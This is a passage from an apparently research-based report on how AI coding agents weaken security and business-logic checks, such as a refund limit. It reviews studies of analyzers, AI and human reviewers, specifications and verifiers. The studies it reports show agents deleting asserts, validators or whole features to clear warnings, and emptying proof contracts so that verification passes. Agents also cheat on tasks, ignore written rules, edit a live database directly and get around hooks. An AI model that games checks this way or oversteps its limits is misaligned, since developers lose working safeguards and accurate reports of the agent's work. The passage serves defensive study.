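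That result seems to conflict with Duarte and colleagues' study, in which the plain agent found only 3 of 30 flaws. The two studies used different models, but they also gave different instructions. Yang and colleagues told the agent which endpoint to examine, whereas the plain agent had to search an entire application and used on average 59 of its 200 permitted turns. Much of the difficulty seems to be in finding which part of the application to examine.

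In a test that resembles the weakening of business-logic checks, Yang and colleagues took repaired code and damaged the check that the repair had added, so that the original attack worked again. In 20 cases they substituted a weaker permission, in nine they made the program log a failed check and carry on, and in four they made the check test the wrong person. Of the 31 cases that every tool completed, FLINT flagged 24, Claude Code 27 and OpenAI's Codex 30. These tools can evidently detect many weakened permission checks when told where to look, but the test didn't include limits on amounts.

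A language model might well flag the missing refund limit, because few shops want to refund more than the customer paid. If an agent raised the threshold for a manager's approval from 500 to 5,000 euros, the model would have much less evidence that the change was wrong, since both figures are plausible.

Results on well-known programs may also overstate performance on a company's private code. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents 132 business-logic flaws in running applications, after removing names and other details that could identify the software. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. On a subset of 20 flaws, restoring the identifying details raised the agents' success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%. Memory can't explain all the results above, since FLINT also found 112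 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported publicly. But a company's own refund program is unfamiliar to any model, so its identifying details would help little.

### Comparing the two versions of a change

A tool can compare the code before and after a change and flag every condition that the change removed or loosened in files that handle money or permissions. It doesn't need to infer the business rule, because the old check shows what the program used to reject.

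For simple conditions, the tool can determine whether a change makes a check stricter or looser. The old refund function refused a request if `amount > order.paid`. The agent's version refuses it only if the currencies match and `amount > order.paid`. Any request that meets both conditions also meets the second alone, so the new version refuses the same requests or fewer. Raising a threshold from 500 to 5,000 has the same effect, and deleting the check removes all of its refusals.

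The right fix also makes the program refuse fewer requests, because it permits the 110-dollar refund. So the tool would flag both fixes, and someone who knows the business rules would still have to identify the harmful one.

An agent can weaken a check without changing any condition, for example by dropping the call to `check_refund_limit` or adding a page that calls `pay_out` directly. A static analyzer can detect these changes only if it also tracks which checks run before each payout.

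False alarms are the main drawback of flagging every loosened condition. In a hypothetical company, 50 of every 1,000 changes remove or loosen a condition in a sensitive file, and five of those 50 do harm. A tool that flags all 50 catches all five, but nine in ten flags are false alarms. If each flag takes ten minutes to examine, the company spends 500 minutes finding five harmful changes, or 100 minutes each.

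The next table adds two variations. In one, a second filter dismisses 36 of the 45 flags on harmless changes, but also one flag on a harmful change. In the other, far more changes trigger a flag.

| Invented scenario, per 1,000 changes | Flags | Harmful changes among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every removed or loosened condition | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Add a filter that misses one harmful change | 13 | 4 | 69% |
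| Flag 60% of all changes | 600 | 5 | 99% |

The last row uses a real rate from *Just-in-Time Detection of Protection-Impacting Changes on WordPress and MediaWiki* (Barrak, 2018). The study compared 211 pairs of WordPress releases and 193 pairs of MediaWiki releases, using an analysis that determines which privileges a user needs for the program to reach each line. About 60% of the commits affected these protections. That figure includes commits that didn't reduce protection, so a tool that flags only loosened checks would raise fewer alarms. But at that rate, flagging every change that affects a permission would probably be almost useless in such projects.

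How a tool counts security regressions also matters. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied language models that repeatedly repaired infrastructure code, which describes the servers and storage a company rents from a cloud provider. After each repair, an analyzer called Checkov tested the code against a list of security rules. They counted a regression when the code passed a rule in one version and failed it in the next.

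At least one regression occurred in 13.8% of the task runs by the broad count, but in only 3.3% by a strict count, which required the rule to pass everywhere before and fail everywhere afterwards. Agyekum and Santos attribute most of the difference to measurement problems, because one rule often applies to several resources and the repairs frequently rearranged them. But the strict count would also miss a real partial loss, such as when only one of two encrypted storage areas stays encrypted. A tool that reports only complete losses would likewise miss an exception for foreign currencies, which is also a partial loss.

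The rules in that study apply to any company, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, are old. A closer test of removed checks would use material like that in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reverses part of each of 37 published security repairs so that the proposed change visibly removes a protection. Each change is paired with a harmless version containing the complete repair, which helps identify tools that flag all security-related code.

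A tool can also flag an unsafe change for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues describe a reviewing tool that blocked a change for exposing a secret in the browser but overlooked the missing ownership check that made the change unsafe. Fixing only the reported problem would have left the ownership check missing.

### An unchanged Bandit report

Static analyzers can also make agents' edits look misleadingly safe. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 proposed changes by five coding agents. All were labelled as refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The researchers ran the static analyzer Bandit on 2,528 files before and after the agents edited them. The number of security findings stayed the same in 91.77% of the files, rose in 4.71% and fell in 3.52%.

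The result says little about business-logic checks. If an agent deletes a refund limit written as an ordinary comparison, Bandit reports the same number of findings before and after, just as it does for a harmless edit. In terms of probability,

odds of a weakened check, given an unchanged count = prior odds × P(unchanged if weakened) / P(unchanged if not weakened).

Bandit has no rule about business-logic limits, so a file that lost a business-logic check should be about as likely to have an unchanged count of security problems as a file that didn't. If 1% of the edited files had lost a check, roughly 1% of the files with an unchanged count would have lost one too. The researchers also calculated the net change, so a file was classed as unchanged if the agent removed one security problem and introduced another.

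A lower count can even result from removing a check. Python's `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false. Bandit's rule B101 discourages it, because Python skips these statements when someone runs the program in optimised mode. Suppose the shop had written its limit this way and an agent deleted it:

```diff
- assert amount <= order.paid
  pay_out(order.customer, amount, currency)
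```

When an agent deletes an `assert` that enforces a limit, the analyzer's warning about that `assert` disappears too. The proper repair replaces the `assert` with an ordinary comparison that raises an error. Almukhtar and colleagues read 100 of the edits that had removed the most findings, 30 of them chosen for their Bandit results. They recorded 16 deletions of an `assert` and only four replacements with an explicit check. Agents therefore often clear this warning by deletion, but the figures don't measure how often they remove protection, because the researchers chose extreme cases and some of the deleted statements may have been redundant.

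Teams that make agents fix every analyzer warning before finishing risk having an agent delete an `assert` that enforces a business rule. Agyekum and Santos cite an earlier experiment in which accepting only code that passed a static analyzer raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. That experiment didn't concern business rules, but an agent under such a requirement has the same reason to delete an `assert` that triggers a warning as to delete a comparison that makes a test fail.

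## Can reviewers, human or AI, catch a removed check?

Reviewers can catch a removed check, but many never look, and others don't know the rule that the check enforced. On GitHub, humans record a review of only a minority of the changes that coding agents propose. The best AI reviewers find about three-quarters of the security flaws in real changes to systems software, and fewer of the logic errors. None of the studies below tested removed limits on amounts, so the evidence on business-logic checks is indirect.

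### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers usually work from a diff, which lists the removed and added lines in the format of the earlier snippets. This is the diff of the agent's edit in the refund example:

```diff
- if amount > order.paid:
+ if currency == order.currency and amount > order.paid:
      raise RefundRefused("more than the customer paid")
```

To reject this edit, a reviewer has to see the old line and know the rule. Here the error message reveals most of the rule, but if an agent raised an approval threshold from 500 to 5,000 euros, nothing in the code would reveal the rule. The reviewer also needs a reason to study this line, but the pull request probably has a title like "Fix dollar refunds", and all its tests pass.

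Language models have had particular trouble noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On text from GitHub pull requests, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 40.0%, a measure that falls when a model overlooks missing lines or names lines that are still there. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, all three models they tested scored at least 86.2%. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. These models are old, and current ones may do much better.

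A diff shows that a check was removed only if the agent deleted lines. If the agent instead adds a page that calls `pay_out` directly, skipping the check, the diff shows no deleted lines. An AI reviewer that reads only the finished program can't see deletions at all.

A missing check is easier to catch when the reviewer knows the rule it should enforce. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models grading clinical notes struggle with omissions because an omission leaves no text to point at. A panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. One remedy is to list what the note must contain, so that the model looks for each item. Similarly, if someone has written down the rule "no refund may exceed the payment", a code reviewer can search for the line that enforces it for dollar refunds and find that it is missing.

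### Whether anyone looks

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. AI tools alone reviewed 58.8% of the rest, and humans alone reviewed 10.1%. Overall, about 16% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. The real figure may be higher, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

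Humans don't seem to review agents' changes less often than other changes in the same project. In repositories with both, they reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include short notes such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a recorded review may involve very little reading.

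People who do review AI-written code may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or more mistakes to correct.

Reviewers also check a change more closely when it visibly concerns security. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' security-related pull requests got more than twice as many review comments as their other pull requests, took longer to review and were less likely to be merged. The refund edit would probably not get this extra scrutiny, because its ticket and pull request describe a currency bug.

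### Small edits inside moved code

Agents often restructure code while doing something else. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 51,412 refactorings, such as renaming a variable or moving a class, in agents' commits to Java projects. Of these, 36.6% were in commits whose messages did not state an intention to refactor.

The true share of unannounced refactorings may be higher. Horikawa and colleagues counted a message as stating the intention to refactor if it matched any of 87 patterns, some as general as words beginning with "fix" or "add". A message like "Fix dollar refunds" would therefore count as announcing a refactoring. The result also may not hold for other agents, because OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits.

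Most refactorings are harmless, but when one is mixed into a bug fix, the reviewer has to separate the lines that change the program's behaviour from the lines that only moved. In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, Schneier (2025) describes a case where a language model changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving a block of code to another file. "Break" ends a loop, while "continue" starts its next round, so an error-logging statement turned into an infinite loop and crashed the system. A reader commenting on the post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review to confirm that the refactoring was correct.

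The crash had nothing to do with business rules, and it announced itself. An agent could alter a limit in the same way without causing any error. In this invented diff, it moves the approval rule to a new file:

```diff
  orders.py
- def check_approval(amount, manager_approved):
-     if amount > 500 and not manager_approved:
-         raise RefundRefused("needs a manager")

  limits.py
+ def check_approval(amount, manager_approved):
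+     if amount > 5000 and not manager_approved:
+         raise RefundRefused("needs a manager")
```

The diff shows three lines removed and three added, and a reviewer who assumes the code was only moved may not compare them. In a move of several hundred lines, an extra zero is very easy to overlook. Software can do this comparison better than people by matching the moved blocks and displaying only the lines that differ. The same reader suggested running good automated tests on the old and new code, and manually reviewing only the changed lines that the tests don't cover.

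### How many flaws AI reviewers find

The most thorough test of AI review is *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois. It used 265 real changes, almost all of which had introduced a security flaw into one of nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each AI reviewer got the diff, the commit message and the code base, but no hint about the flaw, and earned credit only if it explained the flaw's cause. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the explanations.

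The table gives the share of flaws that each model found, and the average number of problems it reported per change.

| Reviewer | All flaws | Memory-safety flaws | Logic errors | Reports per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | 2.6 |
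| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | 2.2 |

Every model did worse on logic errors (51.5% on average) than on memory-safety flaws (73.1%). Logic errors also made up 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found. These mistakes were in browsers, databases and encryption libraries rather than business rules such as refund limits, and the study doesn't report permission flaws separately. Still, it is reasonable to expect removed business-logic checks to resemble the logic errors more, because whether either counts as a mistake depends on what the program is supposed to do.

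In 68% of the cases where a model missed a flaw, it pointed to a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. This is the same kind of misdiagnosis as in Chen and colleagues' case of the missing ownership check. The models' detection rate also fell when the cause of a flaw was spread over more files, from 69.6% with one relevant file to 38.5% with five or more. This suggests that flaws in permission checks may be harder to catch, because the checks are often several files away from the code they protect.

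Yang and colleagues also had the models review a repaired version of each change, but their scoring could credit a report only if the original flaw was still there, so they did not measure false alarms. Each of the eight models reported at least one problem in most of the repaired changes, and some of those problems may have been real. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.2 reports per repaired change. At that rate, a company that merges 1,000 changes a month would have about 2,200 reports to read.

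Tools built for security review changed the trade-off between missing flaws and making extra reports. GPT-5.6 Sol found 47.5% of the flaws with OpenAI's Codex Security, down from 55.8% without it, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code software raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished, but it cost roughly ten times as much and produced 8.4 reports per change.

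### Working out an unwritten rule

The business-logic flaws in *Discovery or Memorization?*, by Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, are more like refund limits. The agents in that paper attacked running applications rather than reviewing changes, and the best one succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Their failures still suggest what a reviewer who doesn't have the rule would find difficult.

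One flaw was in Graylog, a program for managing log files, where ordinary users are supposed to create access tokens only for their own accounts. The code checked whether the requester was allowed to create tokens, then issued one for whichever account the request specified. An ordinary user could obtain an administrator's token this way. The request and response look the same as in legitimate use, so an agent looking for the flaw has to work out who may create tokens for whom.

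The agent didn't work out the relevant rule in 34.59% of the 1,353 failed attempts, the largest category of failure. For the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, the share was 59.1%. In Gitea, a program for hosting code, a collaborator with read-only access could download an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects there but never recognised that the collaborator should have been refused. Giving agents read access to the source code raised the average success rate only from 11.11% to 18.06%.

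Some of the agents' successes depended on what they already knew about the software. When the researchers restored the names of 20 applications, agents drew on this knowledge in 31.3% of their attempts. For one file-sharing program, Copyparty, their successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. But prior knowledge also misled them, as when an agent built on Kimi K2.6 recognised Gitea and pursued old, unrelated vulnerabilities.

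Newer models may do better than these results suggest. The researchers gave a wider set of models up to an hour and $50 per attempt on ten unsolved flaws, and eight of 160 attempts succeeded. However, the AI companies' safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra.

A reviewer looking at a deleted check has an advantage over these agents, because the deleted line contains the rule the agents failed to work out. The previous section's test of damaged permission checks partly supports this. Agents told which part of the program to examine flagged most of the damaged checks, although they did not see the earlier version. The 23% is therefore probably too pessimistic for removed checks, but may be about right for checks that nobody wrote.

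### Reviewer roles in teams of agents

Some systems use separate agents to plan the work, write the code and review it. To find out whether the reviewer stops insecure code, Bai, Waseem and colleagues at Tampere University ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks that involved repairing insecure code or writing a secure version of it (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026). They confirmed 170 "silent failures", where the result passed the functional checks but was still insecure.

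Multi-agent frameworks produced 115 of the 170. In 87 of those, the flaw followed one of three common routes, each of which passed through a reviewer that did not stop it. In one task, the program had to read files named by a user. The planner didn't mention that users must stay within one folder, the engineer wrote code without that restriction, and the reviewer approved it after checking that it was functionally complete.

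This is weaker evidence against AI review than it first seems. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. The sample also includes only flaws that reached the final output. Flaws that a reviewer caught and the engineer fixed aren't among the 170, so the study can't show how often reviewers catch them. Only 19 of the flaws were in business logic, and most of the 170 were protections that the agent left out or made too weak, not existing checks that it removed.

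A better model might not solve the problem in the file-reading case, where the reviewer compared the code with a plan that was missing the same rule.

### When a check looks unnecessary

Models can often identify a flaw when asked to look for one. In an earlier example, three models recognised most of the flaws they had just copied from nearby code, and Sygnia used a language model to find the hole in the customer sign-up application. But a reviewer with a different task may object to a necessary check, as the product reviewer in Contrast Security's test did to a login check.

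The two results are compatible. A model asked "is this code insecure?" draws on general knowledge of software, which is enough to recognise that strangers shouldn't delete records. A model asked "does this code do only what we specified?" treats every unspecified check as surplus. Company-specific limits are at risk under both questions. General knowledge doesn't establish that refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval, and if the specification doesn't mention the limit either, neither review is likely to catch its removal.

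*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers are replacing human inspection, and recommends specialised models for approving the security of a change. It concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. It proposes training reviewing agents to answer "I don't know" and report their confidence. That would help with the 5,000-euro threshold, where "I don't know" is the correct answer for anyone who hasn't seen the policy, but it would help less with the refund edit if the reviewer is confident that it is a simple currency fix.

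Human reviewers aren't a reliable alternative. Moonwell's faulty price formula passed both Copilot and human review. People do have one advantage with business rules, since a reviewer from the finance department may already know the refund policy, but few pull requests go to that department.

Giving an AI reviewer the rule should help, but the reviewer can still misapply it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models judging whether code meets its requirements tend to find fault with correct code. It links this bias to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes. *SGCR* (2025) proposes tying every review comment to a written project rule. A developer could then at least look up the rule and dismiss the comment if the reviewer misread it.

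### Proposals for review pipelines

Contrast Security, which sells security software, drew three recommendations from its experiments.

No reviewer concerned with features or product fit should be able to cause a security check to be removed. A company could give security findings priority over other findings of the same severity, or list the checks that each revision must preserve. It could also run a separate auditor that searches every diff for deleted security checks. The only evidence is the incident with the login check. Contrast Security doesn't report repeating the test with any of these safeguards, so their effect is unknown.

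This recommendation has two gaps for business logic. It protects only what somebody has classified as security, and a company might well classify a refund limit as a product decision. It also assumes that a reviewer's complaint caused the removal. In the refund example, the agent weakens the check before any review, so the auditor is the suggested safeguard best suited to catching it. Such an auditor would be doing the version comparison described in the previous section, with the same problem of false alarms.

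Contrast Security's second recommendation is to bring in a person if the reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds. It reasons that a lasting disagreement usually means the specification is ambiguous or people disagree about the feature, and another round of AI review can't settle either. Contrast Security didn't test this. *ImpossibleBench* provides some indirect support, since GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they could stop and flag a faulty task for a human. But escalation doesn't help when all the reviewers agree, and they may all approve a change that weakens a check if none of them knows the rule.

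The third recommendation is to review the specification before anyone writes code. Contrast Security ran a small test of this one, giving six specifications to four AI reviewers, who looked at trust, access control, architecture and data handling. Four of the specifications had deliberate design flaws, and the reviewers flagged all four. The other two were supposed to be secure, but the reviewers found real gaps in those as well. One of these specified how the program must sign its login tokens but did not require it to reject tokens signed by another method, a known weakness that lets attackers forge tokens.

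The reviewers caught all four flaws, which is encouraging, but four is too few to estimate their catch rate precisely. Even if they caught only 40% of such flaws in the long run, they would catch four in a row about once in 40 tries. The two control specifications turned out to have gaps, so the test can't show how often the reviewers raise false alarms about a sound specification.

An industrial report, *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), provides some independent support. A language model extracted checkable rules from written requirements before auditing the code. The extraction exposed many requirements that contradicted each other or could not be verified, and the audit found a high-priority bug in a mature WiFi code base. The report describes its evidence as preliminary.

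Neither test measured whether reviewing the specification leads agents to remove fewer checks, but the case of the deleted login check gives a reason to expect that it would. If the specification had said that only administrators may delete records, the product reviewer would have had no grounds to object to the check and would have had to object to its removal.

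## Does writing the rules down as a specification prevent it?

A specification states what a program must and must not do. Writing one helps, but how much it helps depends on what happens when an agent violates it. Agents always follow some written instructions but never follow others. They repair most violations when a separate program reports them, though sometimes by deleting the code that broke the rule. A mathematical proof that the code obeys the rule protects best, but few companies write business software in a form that tools can verify.

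### The refund rule as an instruction, an enforced rule and a contract

An instruction is text in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. For the refund example it might read:

```markdown
A refund must never be worth more than the customer paid.
Convert the amount into the order's currency before comparing.
Ask before changing this check.
```

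If the agent ignores the instruction, nothing stops it.

An enforced rule is one that a separate program tests whenever somebody proposes a change, and that can block the change. It might be a test:

```python
def test_foreign_refund_above_payment():
    order = Order(paid=100, currency="EUR")
    with raises(RefundRefused):
        refund(order, 5000, "USD")
```

This test catches the agent's currency exception, but somebody had to think of the case. The shop could also enforce a rule about the code's structure, such as "only the `refund` function may call `pay_out`". That would catch a new page that bypasses the check, but not an exception inside `refund`.

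A contract is a statement about a function that a tool can prove for every possible input. Its preconditions must hold when the function starts, and its postconditions must hold when it finishes. The calling code is responsible for the preconditions, and the function for the postconditions. Here is a contract for `pay_out` in simplified notation, where the function now receives the whole order:

```text
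pay_out(order, amount, currency)
  requires convert(amount, currency, order.currency) <= order.paid
  ensures  order.refunded == old(order.refunded)
                             + convert(amount, currency, order.currency)
```

The precondition is the refund limit. The postcondition requires the program to record the refund, where `old` means the value before the call. At each call to `pay_out`, a tool called a verifier tries to prove the precondition from the code that runs before it. The verifier has to prove *v* ≤ *p*, where *v* is the value of the requested amount *a* in the order's currency and *p* is what the customer paid.

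| Version of `refund` | What its check guarantees before the payout | Does *v* ≤ *p* follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *a* ≤ *p* | No. On a 110-dollar order, 110 euros passes, but *v* is 121 dollars |
| Right fix | *v* ≤ *p* | Yes |
| Agent's fix | *a* ≤ *p*, or the currencies differ | No. On a 100-euro order, 5,000 dollars passes, but *v* is about 4,545 euros |

The verifier rejects the agent's fix even if nobody thought of a 5,000-dollar refund. It would also have rejected the original code, so the shop would have found the missing conversion before a customer did. It also rejects code that deletes the check or adds a new page that calls `pay_out` without one, because every call has to satisfy the precondition. But the proof covers only what the contract states, so it still succeeds if, for example, `convert` uses a wrong exchange rate.

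### Authorization policies outside the application

A company can also move its permission rules out of the application into a separate policy. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, is an example. The application sends a request that states who wants to do what to which record, and Cedar returns "allow" or "deny". The shop might have these two policies:

```text
permit (principal in Role::"support", action == Action::"refund", resource)
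when { context.value <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.value > resource.paid };
```

The `permit` policy lets support workers refund up to 500 euros. The `forbid` policy blocks any refund worth more than the customer paid, and it overrides every `permit`. Cedar denies anything that no policy permits.

Cedar's language is simple enough for software to prove whether an edited policy allows any request that the old one denied. If an agent raises a refund limit from 500 to 5,000, the software can report exactly which refunds the change newly allows, but somebody still has to decide whether the company wanted to allow them.

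The weak point is the connection between the application and Cedar. An agent can leave both policies untouched and remove the call to Cedar, or it can send Cedar a value of zero for every refund in a foreign currency.

### How well AI writes proofs

Verification used to need specialists, because a programmer usually has to supply intermediate steps of the proof, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Coding agents can now do much of this work. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code wrote specifications, programs and proofs for published algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

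*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) summarises results for Verus, which verifies Rust programs. In one study, the best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight real projects. Another system verified 128 of 129 functions in a set of data-structure modules. The first study used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones probably do better.

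These results don't transfer directly to a shop's refund code. Developers had already verified the eight projects with Verus, so the contracts existed. A typical business application has no contracts, and it relies on databases, payment providers and libraries whose behaviour a verifier must assume without proof. Someone who knows the business rules would have to write the contracts first.

An agent can also make a proof succeed by weakening what has to be proved. If it replaces a postcondition with "true", any code satisfies the contract. If it adds a precondition that can never hold, the verifier has nothing to prove inside the function. Dafny also has attributes that accept a statement without proof or skip the verification of a function. The title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on verified code by language models, describes the outcome. A proof protects the refund limit only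 if the agent can't change the contract or switch off the verifier.

### Instructions that agents read

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files in public repositories with the commits that agents made while those files were in force. A language model turned each concrete instruction into a script that tests whether a commit complies. Of the 2,053 instructions evaluated this way, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

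The evidence on any single instruction is thin, since half of them had three relevant commits or fewer. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never. The scripts are a bigger concern, because only 71.3% of those in a manually reviewed sample tested their instruction correctly.

Hardly any of the instructions resembled a refund limit. Most were about implementation details, tests or documentation, and only 18 were about security. The scripts also had no access to a list of removed lines, so they were less suited to verifying instructions about what an agent must keep. The study therefore shows that agents ignore many written instructions, but it doesn't measure how often they would ignore one that protects a check.

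An agent can read a rule and still break it, as the office scenarios in an earlier section showed. In one bug report that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a user told an agent not to modify any existing code. The agent changed core configuration files anyway, and the system no longer started.

Adding more requirements can make the program worse in other ways. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service under increasingly detailed structural requirements, such as which database to use, how to divide the code into layers, and which library should handle database access. The required behaviour stayed the same, and 291 automatic assertions tested it. Eight combinations of model and agent software did reasonably well without the structural requirements. When all the requirements applied, the share of assertions these eight passed fell by 30 percentage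 points on average.

The agents mostly obeyed the structural requirements. The average drop was still 28 points when the researchers didn't penalise violations, so nearly all of it came from programs that behaved wrongly. An agent can therefore follow every structural requirement in a specification and still get the program's behaviour wrong. Requiring a particular database lowered scores by 14 or 19 points, depending on the database, and requiring layers lowered them by nine. None of the added requirements was a business rule, and the study used models such as GPT-5.2 that newer ones have since replaced, so the results are weak evidence that a longer list of refund rules lowers quality.

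### Walls and signs

Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, describes building a social app for live music with coding agents and logging 64 of their mistakes. In 19 of these, the agent knew a rule and broke it. In one case, a band was on stage but the app still listed the concert as upcoming. The agent's memory contained a rule that all database changes must go through migrations, which are scripts stored with the code. The agent edited the live database directly instead, and when Meiklejohn asked why, it cited urgency. The edit also removed the chance to see whether the agent's code fix worked.

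Meiklejohn's *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026) reports that written reminders didn't help. The agent saved a note after each failure and then repeated the failure. Automatic barriers did reduce some kinds of mistake. One was a hook, a script that ran before the agent's commands and blocked direct writes to the database.

This is one developer's experience with one app, and the broken rules governed the agent's work, not what the app's users may do. Meiklejohn qualified the conclusion 11 days later in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026). By then, every pull request had to include a file that declared its risks and pointed to evidence of testing. Agents skipped, broke or got around this requirement nine times, in part because one of the scripts behind it ran only where somebody had installed it.

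One pull request met every requirement but still blanked almost every page of the app. The tests missed the failure because they covered only the loading screen. Meiklejohn's *Babysitting the Agent* (2026) adds that each new hook stops one form of a mistake, but the agent then finds another. A safeguard for a refund limit therefore has to test the limit itself, because checking for a completed form or for one way of bypassing the limit leaves other ways open.

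### Repairs with and without an external checker

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested whether agents repair rule violations better when a separate program reports them. The program is CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's own company sells.

Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. A few defects could be spotted from the code alone, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Most broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on importing web code into the data layer or a requirement that every new command come with a test. Claude Code then worked on each pull request five times with each of three models.

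Without the checker, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. With the checker, it had to fix the reported violations. Each report gave a location and a goal but no finished patch, and the agent could try a second time if violations remained. A run counted as a repair only if the code compiled and kept the new feature.

| Model (125 runs each way) | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with checker |
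|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 runs | 7 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 runs | 2 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 runs | 0 runs |

"Feature removed" mostly means that the agent deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added. This removes the violation, but also the feature the developer wanted. Fable 5.1, the largest model, did this in 35% of the runs where it worked alone. The checker also counts such deletions as violations. When Wynter switched off that part of the checker, removals rose to 19 runs for Haiku, 29 for Sonnet and 17 for Fable. An evaluation that checked only whether the violation was gone would have counted all of these as successes.

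The checker helped most with rules that aren't visible in the code. When the defect was visible in the code, the models working alone repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When the defect broke an architectural rule, they repaired it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs alone and in 35 to 45 with the checker. Access to the rule mattered more than model size. Sonnet with the checker repaired the defect in twice as many runs as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. Comments from GitHub's Copilot, which had no list of the projects' rules, made no significant difference.

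Nine free static analysis tools in their standard settings, including Semgrep and SonarQube, together detected eight of the 31 defects. The checker detected all 31, but its configuration contained the kinds of rules that Wynter then broke. As Wynter acknowledges, the comparison therefore measures the value of giving a tool the rules, not which tool is better. A company with an incomplete set of rules would gain less. The agents with the checker also had different instructions and could have a second session, so the checker's reports may not account for the whole difference.

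The finding closest to weakened checks is a side effect of following a rule about imports. In two Python pull requests, the planted defect was a forbidden import into the part of the program that describes data. In 21 runs, the agent satisfied the rule by deleting a validator, a piece of code that tests whether data is acceptable, and nothing else took over its job. The validator's file was still there, so the search for deleted files missed the loss. Eight of these runs had the checker fully switched on. Wynter doesn't describe what the validators tested, so they may not have enforced business rules, but the agents did remove existing checks to comply with a specification. If a company enforces a rule about imports but not its refund limit, an agent may remove the limit to satisfy the import rule.

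Agents can also rely on a checker too much. One pull request left four calls to a function broken, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had fixed the whole defect every time without the checker.

### Turning instructions and rejected repairs into tests

A company that already has an instruction file could convert it into enforced rules. In *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), a language model rewrites each instruction as a complete statement and generates a test for it. Some tests intercept commands, so an agent that tries a forbidden build command gets an error message and the reason. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or for imports between the wrong parts of the program. If a rule depends on meaning, a language model judges the change, but it can only issue a warning.

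On 300 bug-fixing tasks, 88.3% of the final changes made with ContextCov had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent only read the instructions and 50.3% when a second language model criticised its work. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs with ContextCov (57.3%) than when it only read the instructions (53.0%).

ContextCov's compliance figures overstate how well it works, because compliance was measured with the same tests its agents had already used to correct their work. The tests also make mistakes. Human reviewers checked a sample of the violations the tests reported in existing code and confirmed 82.8% of them.

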